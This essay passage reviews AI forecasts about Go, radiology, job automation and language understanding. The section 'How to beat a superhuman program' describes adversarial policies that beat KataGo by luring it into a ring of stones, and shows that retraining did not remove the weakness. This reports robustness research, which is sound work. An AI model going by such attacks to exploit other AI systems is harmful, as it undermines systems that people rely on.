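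In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita published a forecast extrapolated from the record of Go programs, expecting them to overtake humans in four years. He was one year off. Brundage (2016) reports this forecast in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written between the Fan and Lee matches. He acknowledges that the later slowdown would probably have changed the estimate, but doubts that any such extrapolation would have given ten years or more. The dates calculated here narrowly support Brundage's view.

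Brundage also disputes the common claim that experts had thought the victory was a decade away. Nobody had surveyed them rigorously, and in 2015 the game researcher Michael Bowling said it would take at most five years. Brundage and others had publicly called Coulom too pessimistic before DeepMind announced its result. This is fair evidence against a consensus, though, like the claim of a consensus, it rests on a few people's remarks.

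A different measure of progress gives a date that is much too late. In *The New Chess World Champion* (2014), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used an estimate of how many skill levels separate a beginner from the champion, where a player at each level scores 75% against the level below. Chess had 11 levels, the Japanese game shogi had 14 and Go had 25. Computers had nearly caught the best humans at shogi, and at about nine years per level, Go's 11 additional levels would take 99 years. Regan warned Go players not to count on this, because programs also improve through better algorithms, sometimes in sudden jumps.

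Go programs had already made one such jump. *Learning to Play* (2026) places programs with hand-written rules at a medium amateur level, those with Monte Carlo tree search at a strong amateur level, and the AlphaGo family above all humans. Signs of the second jump had appeared by December 2014. A neural network from researchers at Google and in Toronto could predict 55% of professionals' moves, and it beat the older program GNU Go in 97% of games without looking ahead.

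DeepMind also spent far more than earlier teams. It had 15 to 20 people on the project, and AlphaGo played Fan on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. Brundage estimates that AlphaGo's smallest tested version, with 48 processors and one graphics chip, was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. Forecasters could not have predicted this investment by extrapolating from the results of small teams with modest computers.

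Before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, Brundage extrapolated from the relationship between the program's hardware and its strength, and found that longer thinking time alone might bring it to Lee's level. He gave it "a very good chance" of winning. By then, the trend in AlphaGo's own performance was more useful for forecasting than the record of earlier Go programs.

### How to beat a superhuman program

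Programs descended from these ideas are now far stronger than any professional, but they have weaknesses that a good human player does not. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest public programs. The attacking program gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save the stones.

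The attacker won all 1,048 games against a version of KataGo that did not search ahead, and 973 of 1,000 when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that amateurs easily beat the attacker, which was not a strong Go player in general. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned its method from the game records and won without computer help in more than 90% of games against a top-ranked program.

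KataGo's developer responded by training it on positions from such attacks, which made the attack harder but did not remove the weakness. At first, the original attacker won only 118 of 2,000 games against a new version that did not search, and none of 400 when that version searched. The researchers then trained the attacker further, and it began winning again with a ring in a different place. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), another new attacker won 56% of games against an updated KataGo that examined 65,536 positions per move.

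The problem remained open in December 2025, when *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* listed these attacks among the imperfections of such programs. It also noted that ELF OpenGo, a strong program, often mishandled ladders, a pattern beginners learn. No complete defence seems to have appeared in 2026.

A person who can beat a champion can also notice when a large group is in danger. KataGo can beat champions but doesn't reliably detect that danger. The comparison is not quite fair, since the attacker played a huge number of practice games against a fixed opponent, and nobody can train against a professional that way. But a professional who lost to the ring once would look out for it in the next game, whereas KataGo keeps losing to it until someone retrains the program.

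## Radiologists and the order in which jobs would be automated, 2013 to 2026

Unlike playing Go, most occupations combine many tasks, so a machine can excel at one of them without replacing anyone. The best-known forecast to face this problem was about radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical scans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, whom he compared to the cartoon coyote that has already run off the cliff. Data Skeptic quoted him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists in five years, though "it might be ten".

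Hinton argued that a network "can get a lot more experience" than a doctor, according to a slightly paraphrased version of his remarks in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the audience, recalls that nobody on stage objected and that the argument seemed compelling. Gans distinguishes the forecast that AI would take over diagnosis from images and the advice to stop training radiologists. The advice follows from the forecast only if radiologists do little besides diagnose from images and the number of scans stays about the same.

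### How well machines read scans

The forecast about images was more accurate than its reputation suggests. Mousa notes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that CheXNet, a network released in 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed 1,614 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

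Most of these devices needed only to be substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that researchers found registered prospective trials for three of 1,059 radiology devices.

The best clinical evidence comes from a Swedish trial in which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Without AI, two radiologists read each scan. With AI, software decided whether a scan needed one reader or two, and helped them find suspicious areas. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. An earlier analysis of the trial found that the software cut the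 radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ICT Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Radiologists still read the scans, so the trial did not test software working alone.

Older software had also done well in trials and then poorly in clinics. By 2010, American radiologists used computer-aided detection for about 74% of mammograms. Mousa describes a study of 43 clinics in which the seven that adopted such software performed 20% more biopsies but found no more cancers. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who used the software caught barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without it caught 68%. The gap was widest when the software had missed the tumour, probably because doctors assumed an unmarked film was clean.

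General-purpose chatbots have improved quickly at radiology. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) used 50 difficult cases. Radiologists diagnosed 83% of them correctly, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Within a few months, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 51%, according to CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. In a 2026 version with 200 cases, the best model was nearly as accurate as the radiologists, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

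The new version also tests whether a model expresses less confidence in answers that are more likely to be wrong. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. A model that gets 60% of the cases right and the rest wrong, all with full confidence, scores 400 out of 2,000. It would score 1,200 if it answered "I don't know" to the cases it got wrong. The radiologists scored 988.7 and the best model 758. On accuracy alone, the ten-year version of Hinton's forecast was close, and for some single conditions it was right.

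### From reading scans to doing the job

The advice to stop training radiologists was much worse. The number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% in ten years, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. In May 2026 there were 7,469 job postings, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Mousa puts that year's average at $520,000, which was still over 48% more than in 2015. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places.

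Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which staff radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. The table breaks the job down further.

| Part of the job | What software could do by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Check an image for one common condition | Often matched or beat specialists in tests |
| Notice anything important in an image | Specialised programs each looked for one finding; general models were fairly accurate but overconfident |
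| Write the report | Drafted parts of it, such as the conclusions |
| Choose and supervise the scan | Little; radiologists did this |
| Advise other doctors and talk to patients | Little; radiologists did this |
| Carry out procedures guided by images | Little; radiologists did this |
| Answer for a mistaken diagnosis | Nothing; a physician usually had to sign |

The mistake was to infer that a network that reads chest X-rays as well as a specialist can do the specialist's job. The inference works for people because anyone who reads scans that well has normally been through medical school and can do the rest of the job. A network can learn to read scans without learning the rest, just as MYCIN matched specialists at choosing antibiotics without any representation of the fact that patients can die.

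This would be projection of linked abilities, but Hinton may have made a simpler mistake. In a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he said he had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who "didn't particularly like people" and did nothing but interpret scans. If so, he misjudged the job by thinking it hardly needed a doctor's other skills, rather than crediting the network with those skills.

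Hinton's explanations should also be treated with some caution because he gave them long afterwards. In 2025 he said that he had been speaking only about image analysis and had been wrong about timing but not direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. In 2026 he remembered the statement as "just a lecture at a hospital", although a video shows him on stage at the conference. He may have said the same thing in both places.

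Projection better explains why people overrated the software at reading scans. A radiologist who can spot pneumonia in one hospital can spot it in another, and will also notice a broken rib on the same scan. Mousa reports that programs can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy on images from other hospitals. One program labelled surgical staples as bleeding because they made bright streaks. Anyone who read "beats radiologists at detecting pneumonia" as "reads chest X-rays better than radiologists" was assuming that a machine with one of these skills also has the others. But Hinton's stated reason was about the amount of training data, so in his case the assumption can only be inferred.

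*Prediction Machines*, a 2018 book that Gans co-wrote, avoided the mistake by looking at what radiologists do. It predicted that people would keep five roles in the short and medium term: choosing the image, using images during procedures, interpreting the machine's output, training machines on new technologies, and overruling the machine. The book left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill these roles.

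### Law, liability and demand

Even a program that could do everything in the table would face regulatory and insurance obstacles. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. The FDA demands much stronger evidence for software that works without a physician, and Mousa notes that malpractice insurers often refuse to cover such software's diagnoses, since one faulty program could harm many patients. These rules exist partly because the software has real weaknesses, so it is hard to tell how much the rules themselves delay automation. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", a claim that AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* reports and disputes.

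Adoption also depends on payment. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) describes software that analyses deposits in the heart's arteries. After insurers agreed to cover it and it received a permanent billing code, its use rose from 1.90% of the relevant scans in late 2025 to 7.09% in the second quarter of 2026. The software presumably did not improve enough in six months to explain that increase.

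None of this explains why the number of radiologists grew. Demand for scans also had to rise. If software did all the image reading and saved radiologists 36% of their time, the same staff could handle 1/0.64 = 1.56 times as many scans, so demand would have to rise by 56% to keep them all busy. If software instead cut reading time by 44%, as in the Swedish trial, it would save about 16% of their total time, and a 19% rise in demand would be enough. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

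It is uncertain how much of their time radiologists spend reading scans, since many now work remotely and do little else. But even a forecaster who knew that reading was only a third of the job could still have expected a third of the jobs to disappear if they assumed that demand would stay constant. Hinton now lists demand first among his reasons for being wrong, saying that cheaper readings led to more scans.

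In the 2026 interview, Hinton applied the lesson to other jobs. He predicted that AI would replace all call-centre workers, reasoning that people wouldn't complain much more about their bills just because calls were cheaper to answer. The interviewer objected that AI was handling simple requests, such as password resets, and leaving workers more time for difficult calls. Hinton considers demand, but he again treats an occupation as mostly one task, here knowing the right answer.

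### Ranking 702 occupations

Three years before Hinton's statement, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 American occupations. *The Future of Employment* (2013) put physicians and surgeons among the safest, at 0.4%.

Their method had three steps:

1. Machine-learning researchers at an Oxford workshop read the task descriptions of 70 occupations and helped label each one 1 if computers could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not.
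2. Frey and Osborne described every occupation by nine scores from a government database. The scores measured manual skill and cramped working conditions, originality and artistic ability, and social skills such as persuasion, negotiation and caring for others.
3. A classifier learned how the scores were related to the 70 labels and used this relationship to give all 702 occupations a probability.

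The classifier treated occupations with similar scores as likely to have similar labels. It calculated the similarity of two occupations as exp(−*d*²/2*ℓ*²), where *d* is the distance between their scores and *ℓ* sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If *ℓ* is 1, two occupations at distance 1 have a similarity of 0.61, and two at distance 3 have a similarity of 0.01.

The paper became famous for its estimate that 47% of American workers were in occupations with a probability of automation above 70%. Frey and Osborne thought computers might be able to do these jobs in perhaps a decade or two, but did not estimate how many would disappear, so high employment in 2026 does not refute them. They also hid some of the labels and found that the classifier could reproduce them well. This showed that the experts' opinions were consistent, but did not test whether they were right.

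Those opinions included the assumption that creative and social work would be hard to automate, and the choice of scores built the same assumption into the model. Language models have since cast doubt on it. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) assessed which tasks a language model could help people do in half the time without loss of quality. Writers and authors, whom Frey and Osborne had given a 4% probability of automation, scored over 80 out of 100 for exposure. Dishwashers and cement masons, whom they had given probabilities of 77% and 94%, had no exposed tasks.

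These occupations fall in nearly opposite order on the two measures, though the measures are not equivalent. A tool that halves the time for a task may leave the job intact, and language models are not the only way to automate work. A dishwashing robot, for example, would change the second comparison. Frey and Osborne knew about Moravec's paradox and counted manual skill as an obstacle to automation, yet many manual jobs still ranked near the top of their list.

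They thought the main obstacle to automating creativity was stating creative values clearly enough to put them into a program, so their view did not rest only on noticing that people find creativity hard. This reasoning is closer to mechanomorphism, since it assumes a computer can use only what somebody has spelled out. Language models learned to write from examples, without anyone first defining good prose.

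Employment data so far fit the newer measure somewhat better. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Those affected included young software developers, although Frey and Osborne had given developers of applications only a 4% probability of automation. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly. Higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic may also have contributed. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), economists at the AI company Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, though they saw signs that firms were hiring fewer young people.

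### Ng's one-second rule

Andrew Ng's 2016 rule was that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second. It ranks tasks instead of occupations. Mitchell sees it as an echo of Herbert Simon's remark that everything interesting in cognition takes longer than the tenth of a second needed "to recognize your mother". But Simon was giving a reason to ignore perception, while Ng wrote after neural networks had become good at it.

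Ng's article in the *Harvard Business Review* gave examples of the rule, including finding abusive posts online and deciding whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian. According to Mousa's figures, machines now make 94% of moderation decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram. Driverless taxis took longer to arrive. The rule also fits part of radiology. In a 1975 experiment by Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine, radiologists who saw a chest X-ray for a fifth of a second were correct about 70% of the time, compared with 97% with unlimited viewing time.

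The program that mistook staples for bleeding is a small counterexample, since a radiologist would recognize staples at a glance. A person can also tell in a second that a remark is sarcastic or that a stack of plates is about to fall, and programs of 2016 were poor at both. The time a quick judgment takes does not reflect the years of experience behind it.

The successful examples all had a large supply of past cases with known answers. Ng himself described the software as a way to get from an input to an output and stressed how much data it needed. Much of the forecast therefore holds without the assumption that quick tasks are easy for machines. Ng never meant the rule to imply that slower tasks were safe from automation. Anyone who used it that way would have been surprised by language models, which soon drafted essays that take people hours.

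### Human time as a unit

Researchers now often measure AI by how long its tasks take people, which looks like Ng's rule with a longer limit. The best-known version comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on mostly software-related tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and fitted a curve to the results:

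P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))),

where *t* is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success declines, and *h* is the model's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For a model with a horizon of one hour and β = 0.7, the curve gives an 80% chance of success on a 15-minute task and 20% on a four-hour one. The horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

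METR tested the link that Ng had assumed between human time and machine difficulty, and found that models failed more often on tasks that took people longer. This is reasonable for software, where a longer task usually has more steps and so more chances to go wrong.

The link does not carry over from one kind of work to another. When METR compared several fields later in 2025, horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. The contrast is even sharper in radiology. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift, or one every three to four minutes if the shift lasted ten hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of over two hours on METR's tasks, but it diagnosed only 30% of the RadLE cases, which were chosen because an expert could diagnose them on sight.

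METR can therefore measure AI systems in human working time without making the anthropomorphic assumption, as long as a horizon describes only the kind of task used to measure it. Someone who concludes that a model with an eight-hour horizon on software can do any job with an eight-hour working day is making that assumption. Forecasts that extend software horizons to predict AGI, such as the AI Futures Project's, need a separate reason to think that progress in software will spread to other work. One possible reason is that AI systems good at programming could speed up AI research, an argument that does not depend on how long tasks take people.

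## Language: what machines were expected to need before they could use it

Using a language draws on almost everything a person knows, so people who doubted that machines could do it usually named something machines lacked, such as knowledge of the world, common sense or experience of the things words refer to. Many recorded their reasons along with their forecasts, which makes it easier to tell whether they went wrong by assuming that machines would need what people need.

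### The box in the pen

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel worked on machine translation at MIT in the early 1950s and became the field's best-known critic. *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (Bar-Hillel, 1954) listed what a good translator of novels needs, including a near-native command of the target language, some knowledge of the author's background, and imagination. *Time*'s Science section reported that he had given up all hope of a machine translating real literature and was aiming at technical prose instead.

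Bar-Hillel (1960) argued in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* that even a children's story could be too hard for a machine to translate. In his example, a boy called Little John looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and French has a different word for each, so a translator has to choose. Any competent reader chooses the playpen without thinking. Bar-Hillel's explanation was that readers know roughly how big these things are, so they know that a toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen. He claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to make the choice, except by a trick that would fail on the next example.

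Bar-Hillel's colleagues had two answers. The first came from the mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had done much to start the field. He thought a machine could determine a word's meaning from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for an intelligent reader. Suppose a program takes "pen" to mean the writing tool whenever "inkstand" is nearby. It will translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but mistranslate "The inkstand was in the pen", where "pen" means an enclosure, although both sentences contain the same words.

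The other answer was to give the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel called this "utterly chimerical" because it would require a universal encyclopedia. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

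Bar-Hillel also warned that partial success made the problem look closer to solved than it was. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. A program that settles all but four of the words, leaving three options for each, reduces the number to 3^4 = 81, but he expected those four words to take many times the effort of the other sixteen. He therefore recommended that human editors correct the machine's drafts, which is how much professional translation works today.

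Margaret Masterman, who led a language research group in Cambridge, had already seen Bar-Hillel's argument and was not persuaded. Masterman (1959) took three of his sentences and proposed to find and address what they had in common. She aimed only for "reasonably idiomatic" translation, a lower standard than the one he had declared unattainable.

Bar-Hillel was right that reading "pen" as "playpen" takes information that Little John's story does not contain. He concluded this by thinking about human readers, but it holds for machines too, since any method that only notes which words are nearby fails on the inkstand sentences. His mistake was to assume that a machine could get the information only if somebody wrote down the facts and the rules for reasoning from them. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), the survey to which this argument was an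 appendix, he also criticized colleagues for overestimating statistics, the approach that eventually worked.

From the late 1980s, researchers built translation programs that learned from large collections of translated text, and after 2014 neural networks became the main method. Training a large language model adjusts its billions of weights to make it better at predicting the next word. A network can predict sentences about children, boxes and playpens more easily if its weights capture which things fit inside which, so training favours such weights, and nobody has to enter the facts. Current chatbots understand that the pen containing Little John's box is a playpen.

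Bar-Hillel's assumption that people would have to state everything explicitly for the machine was closer to mechanomorphism than to anthropomorphic projection. His more careful claim, that fully automatic high-quality translation would not come "in the foreseeable future", held for about half a century.

### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque turned sentences of this kind into a test of machine intelligence, which he developed with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two:

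- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too **big**.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too **small**.

The question is what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU, had published an early example of such a pair.

The questions were designed to rule out shortcuts. Grammar does not help, because both nouns fit the pronoun. Counting which words occur together should not help either, because swapping one word reverses the answer. Levesque and his colleagues concluded that a machine would need to know that a container must be bigger than its contents, and reason from that. They wrote that anything answering a series of these questions correctly was very probably "thinking in the full-bodied sense we usually reserve for people."

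At a competition in 2016, the best program got 58% right, not far above guessing. Two years later, Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google tried a language model. They replaced the pronoun with each noun in turn and had the model calculate which version was more probable. One way to do this is to compare

P("is too big" | "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy")

with

P("is too big" | "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the suitcase"),

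where each P is the probability that the model assigns to the words before the bar if they follow the words after it. The program picks the noun with the higher probability. Trinh and Le got about 64% right, and by 2019 a larger network, with further training on similar problems, reached 90%. People score between 92 and 97%.

Davis and Morgenstern helped write a 2022 paper acknowledging that AI systems had beaten the Winograd Schema Challenge. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis wrote that he had been "confident that GPT-3 would do well" on such schemas, so he looked for the model's weaknesses elsewhere. He found them easily with simple questions, including some about cows.

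Levesque's group correctly observed that people who resolve these pronouns have common sense, and they expected the same of any machine that could do it. They were projecting a link between human abilities onto machines, although they also had an argument for why statistics should fail. That argument was too weak because it ruled out counting pairs of words but not the much more complicated regularities that a large network learns. Whether or not such a network reasons about containers, in 2019 it could pass the test and still fail at questions that any child could answer.

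### The octopus and the bear

A famous recent argument about what language models lack is a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020). Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself.

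The octopus handles small talk well. It does not know what a coconut or a rope is, so when A describes how to build a coconut catapult and asks for comments, it replies with something like "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in similar exchanges. When an angry bear later attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus cannot help.

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller use this story to argue that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker can use it to communicate. To understand an expression is to get from *e* to *i*. The system's training data contains many examples of *e* but no *i*, so Bender and Koller conclude that no amount of text would teach it the relation.

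This claim is hard to test because a model could answer every question perfectly and still not understand, by their definition. But they also predicted that the octopus's replies would fail when the conversation turned to new and practical matters, since people keep having new things to say and it would have to memorize infinitely many replies. They wrote that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", which is a safe prediction because any test the system passes can be called insufficiently sensitive. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay by the language researcher Julian Michael, similarly calls the scenarios "illustrative, not diagnostic".

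Bender and Koller nevertheless tried two of their examples on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. When they typed in A's plea for help with the bear, GPT-2 produced "You're not going to get away with this!" They then put the plea in a story in which a survivalist gives advice. In one of five continuations, the survivalist recommended punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. In another, he said to place the sticks over one's head. They also gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals", which it continued with seven, six, ten and five, and once with no number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

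That last prediction was already false when they presented the paper in July 2020. OpenAI had published its GPT-3 results in May. GPT-3 was a pure language model by Bender and Koller's definition, and after seeing a few worked examples it added two-digit numbers with 100% accuracy and three-digit numbers with about 80%. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so GPT-3 had not simply memorized the sums.

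The bear example is less clear. Today's chatbots give the same advice as park rangers, such as not to run and to back away slowly while looking as large as possible, and they can explain how to tie a knife to a stick. But companies also train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and often on pictures. Bender and Koller explicitly exempted systems with such extra information, so a good answer from a chatbot does not refute their argument.

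Bender and Koller allowed an exception that is a bigger problem for their argument. In one thought experiment, they imagined a model trained on all the Java programs on a large website, and they thought it could never learn to run a program. Colleagues pointed out that such code includes unit tests, short checks that specify what a program should output for a given input. Bender and Koller replied that a learner able to interpret these tests would have "partial grounding in addition to the form". Ordinary text is full of similar material, such as sums with their answers, recipes with descriptions of the finished dish, and accounts of what people did when they met a bear. If this material counts as grounding, the argument does not apply to language models trained on the web, and if it does not count, the argument applies but the prediction about arithmetic was wrong.

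Bender and Koller's central premise concerns the information in the training data and can be stated without mentioning humans. They added a supporting argument from children, who learn words by attending to the same thing as a caregiver. They cite a report that Dutch children who watched German television did not learn German, and conclude that "we should not expect machines to do so either". This is projection of method, stated openly. But the central argument does not depend on it, so it probably did not cause their error, which was to underestimate how much can be learned from text about the world it describes.

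Bender repeated the octopus argument in later slides and added a 2023 thought experiment about a reader shut in the National Library of Thailand who knows no Thai and has no pictures or translations to learn it from. Others looked for evidence inside the models. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that they could read the approximate latitude and longitude of places from a language model's internal activity, and many people took this as proof that the model had learned more than word patterns.

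Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, objected that such a finding does not show understanding. They fed place data that included noisy coordinates into a small, untrained network with random weights and still recovered a rough world map from its activity. Their result is a fair reason for caution about the method, but they gave the network coordinates directly. Gurnee and Tegmark gave their model place names, so its knowledge of where the places are had to come from its training on text.

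### What researchers expected of GPT-3

Many specialists were as surprised as the critics. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Christopher Potts of Stanford recalled giving GPT-3 logic questions to show his group that it was only "a party trick". After several tries, he had to admit that it was much more. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried GPT-3 on problems his doctoral students had worked on, and found that he could probably reproduce five years of a student's work in a month.

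Some researchers had doubted the transformer, the type of network that language models use, which Google introduced in 2017. Ray Mooney of the University of Texas still thinks it is the wrong model of how to process language, and says he did not realize that such a wrong model could do "amazing things" with enough data. If that was his view in 2017, he was projecting a human method onto machines, but he gave this account eight years later.

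In the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a survey of natural language processing researchers found that only 17% agreed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field. Respondents overestimated that share, guessing 47%. Liam Dugan, then a doctoral student, told Quanta Magazine that some of the positions in the survey had sounded to him like those of "nutcases".

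In another survey that summer, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would gain particular abilities, and received answers from 738 of them. Their typical estimate was that AI would have an even chance of being able to write simple Python programs by about 2027. They also thought it would be some years before AI could write a high-school history essay that would earn a high grade and pass a plagiarism check. In the 2016 version of the survey, the estimate for the essay was about 2026.

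ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 and could do both reasonably well. By early 2023, according to New York Magazine's *You Are Not a Parrot*, it was writing college essays good enough that some professors talked of giving up grading. At Princeton, a student showed the linguist Christiane Fellbaum a machine-written paper with her name on it. She leafed through it and took it for her own work until he started laughing.

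These estimates were therefore a few years too late, but the survey did not record the respondents' reasons, so nobody can tell whether they were projecting. Forecasters who relied on trends also underestimated progress. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI scores on a large multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They expected a score of 57% by the middle of 2022, and the actual score was 67.5%.

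### LeCun's table

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, predicted in January 2022 that no model trained on text would ever learn that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed. Everyone knows this, but LeCun told Lex Fridman in a podcast interview that he believed no text in the world explained it, so even a "GPT-5000" would not learn it.

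ChatGPT answered this question correctly within a year. LeCun was right that people learn such facts by looking, and partly right that writers do not bother to state them, but texts about tablecloths, trays and earthquakes imply the fact. His conclusion depended on how much information text contains. Thinking about how people learn suggested the idea to him, but someone could make the same mistake without that comparison, by searching a library for a sentence stating the fact and not finding one.

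Yann LeCun tried again in 2023 with a harder puzzle. Seven gears stand in a circle, each engaged with both its neighbours. If someone turns the third gear clockwise, which way does the seventh turn? Neighbouring gears must turn in opposite directions, and an odd number of gears in a ring cannot alternate, so none of them can move. GPT-4 at first answered incorrectly. It answered correctly after a user added to the prompt that the question came from LeCun, who doubted the abilities of such systems.

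LeCun also offered an argument with no reference to people. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is right is

(1 − *e*)^*n*.

If a model gets one token in a thousand wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. This calculation is correct if errors are independent and can't be corrected. But since late 2024, companies have trained models to reason at length before answering. These models often correct their own mistakes as they reason, and longer reasoning usually improves their answers.

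Yann LeCun has replied to critics that answering questions about the physical world falls far short of understanding it, and in 2024 he called existing AI dumber than a cat. In January 2025 he predicted that within five years nobody "in their right mind" would use large language models as the central component of an AI system. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds the kind of system he thinks will replace them.

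### Marcus's examples and his bets

The psychologist Gary Marcus has probably published more examples of language models failing than anyone else. Marcus and Davis (2020) tested GPT-3 with short stories. In one, a lawyer's suit is dirty but his bathing suit is clean, and GPT-3 wrote that he wore the bathing suit to court. In another, the narrator has left some clothes at the dry cleaner's and asks where they are, and GPT-3 wrote that the narrator had a lot of clothes.

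Single examples like these are poor evidence about the future. Marcus had published similar failures of GPT-2, and *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* reports that GPT-3 handled those cases well. It also describes a user who got very coherent answers by rerunning about one input in four or five, so those answers were selected too. When Marcus and Davis repeated their tests in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), they acknowledged "some improvement" and found that the errors had become subtler.

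A failure also stops being a fair test once it is published. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes a sceptic asking GPT-3 whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. GPT-3's first answer was yes, and further attempts produced contradictory answers. When its answers to such questions later improved, sceptics suspected that someone had corrected them by hand. Marcus usually replies that companies fix the examples while the type of error remains. He has been right about one type of error, fluent falsehoods. In December 2022 he predicted that GPT-4 would still produce them, and it did.

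Gary Marcus's bets are better evidence because they have terms and deadlines. In May 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AI would not reach human-level generality by the end of 2029. Musk would win if AI passed three of five tests, which included understanding a film, cooking in any kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs. Others added money until the stake reached $500,000, but Musk did not accept.

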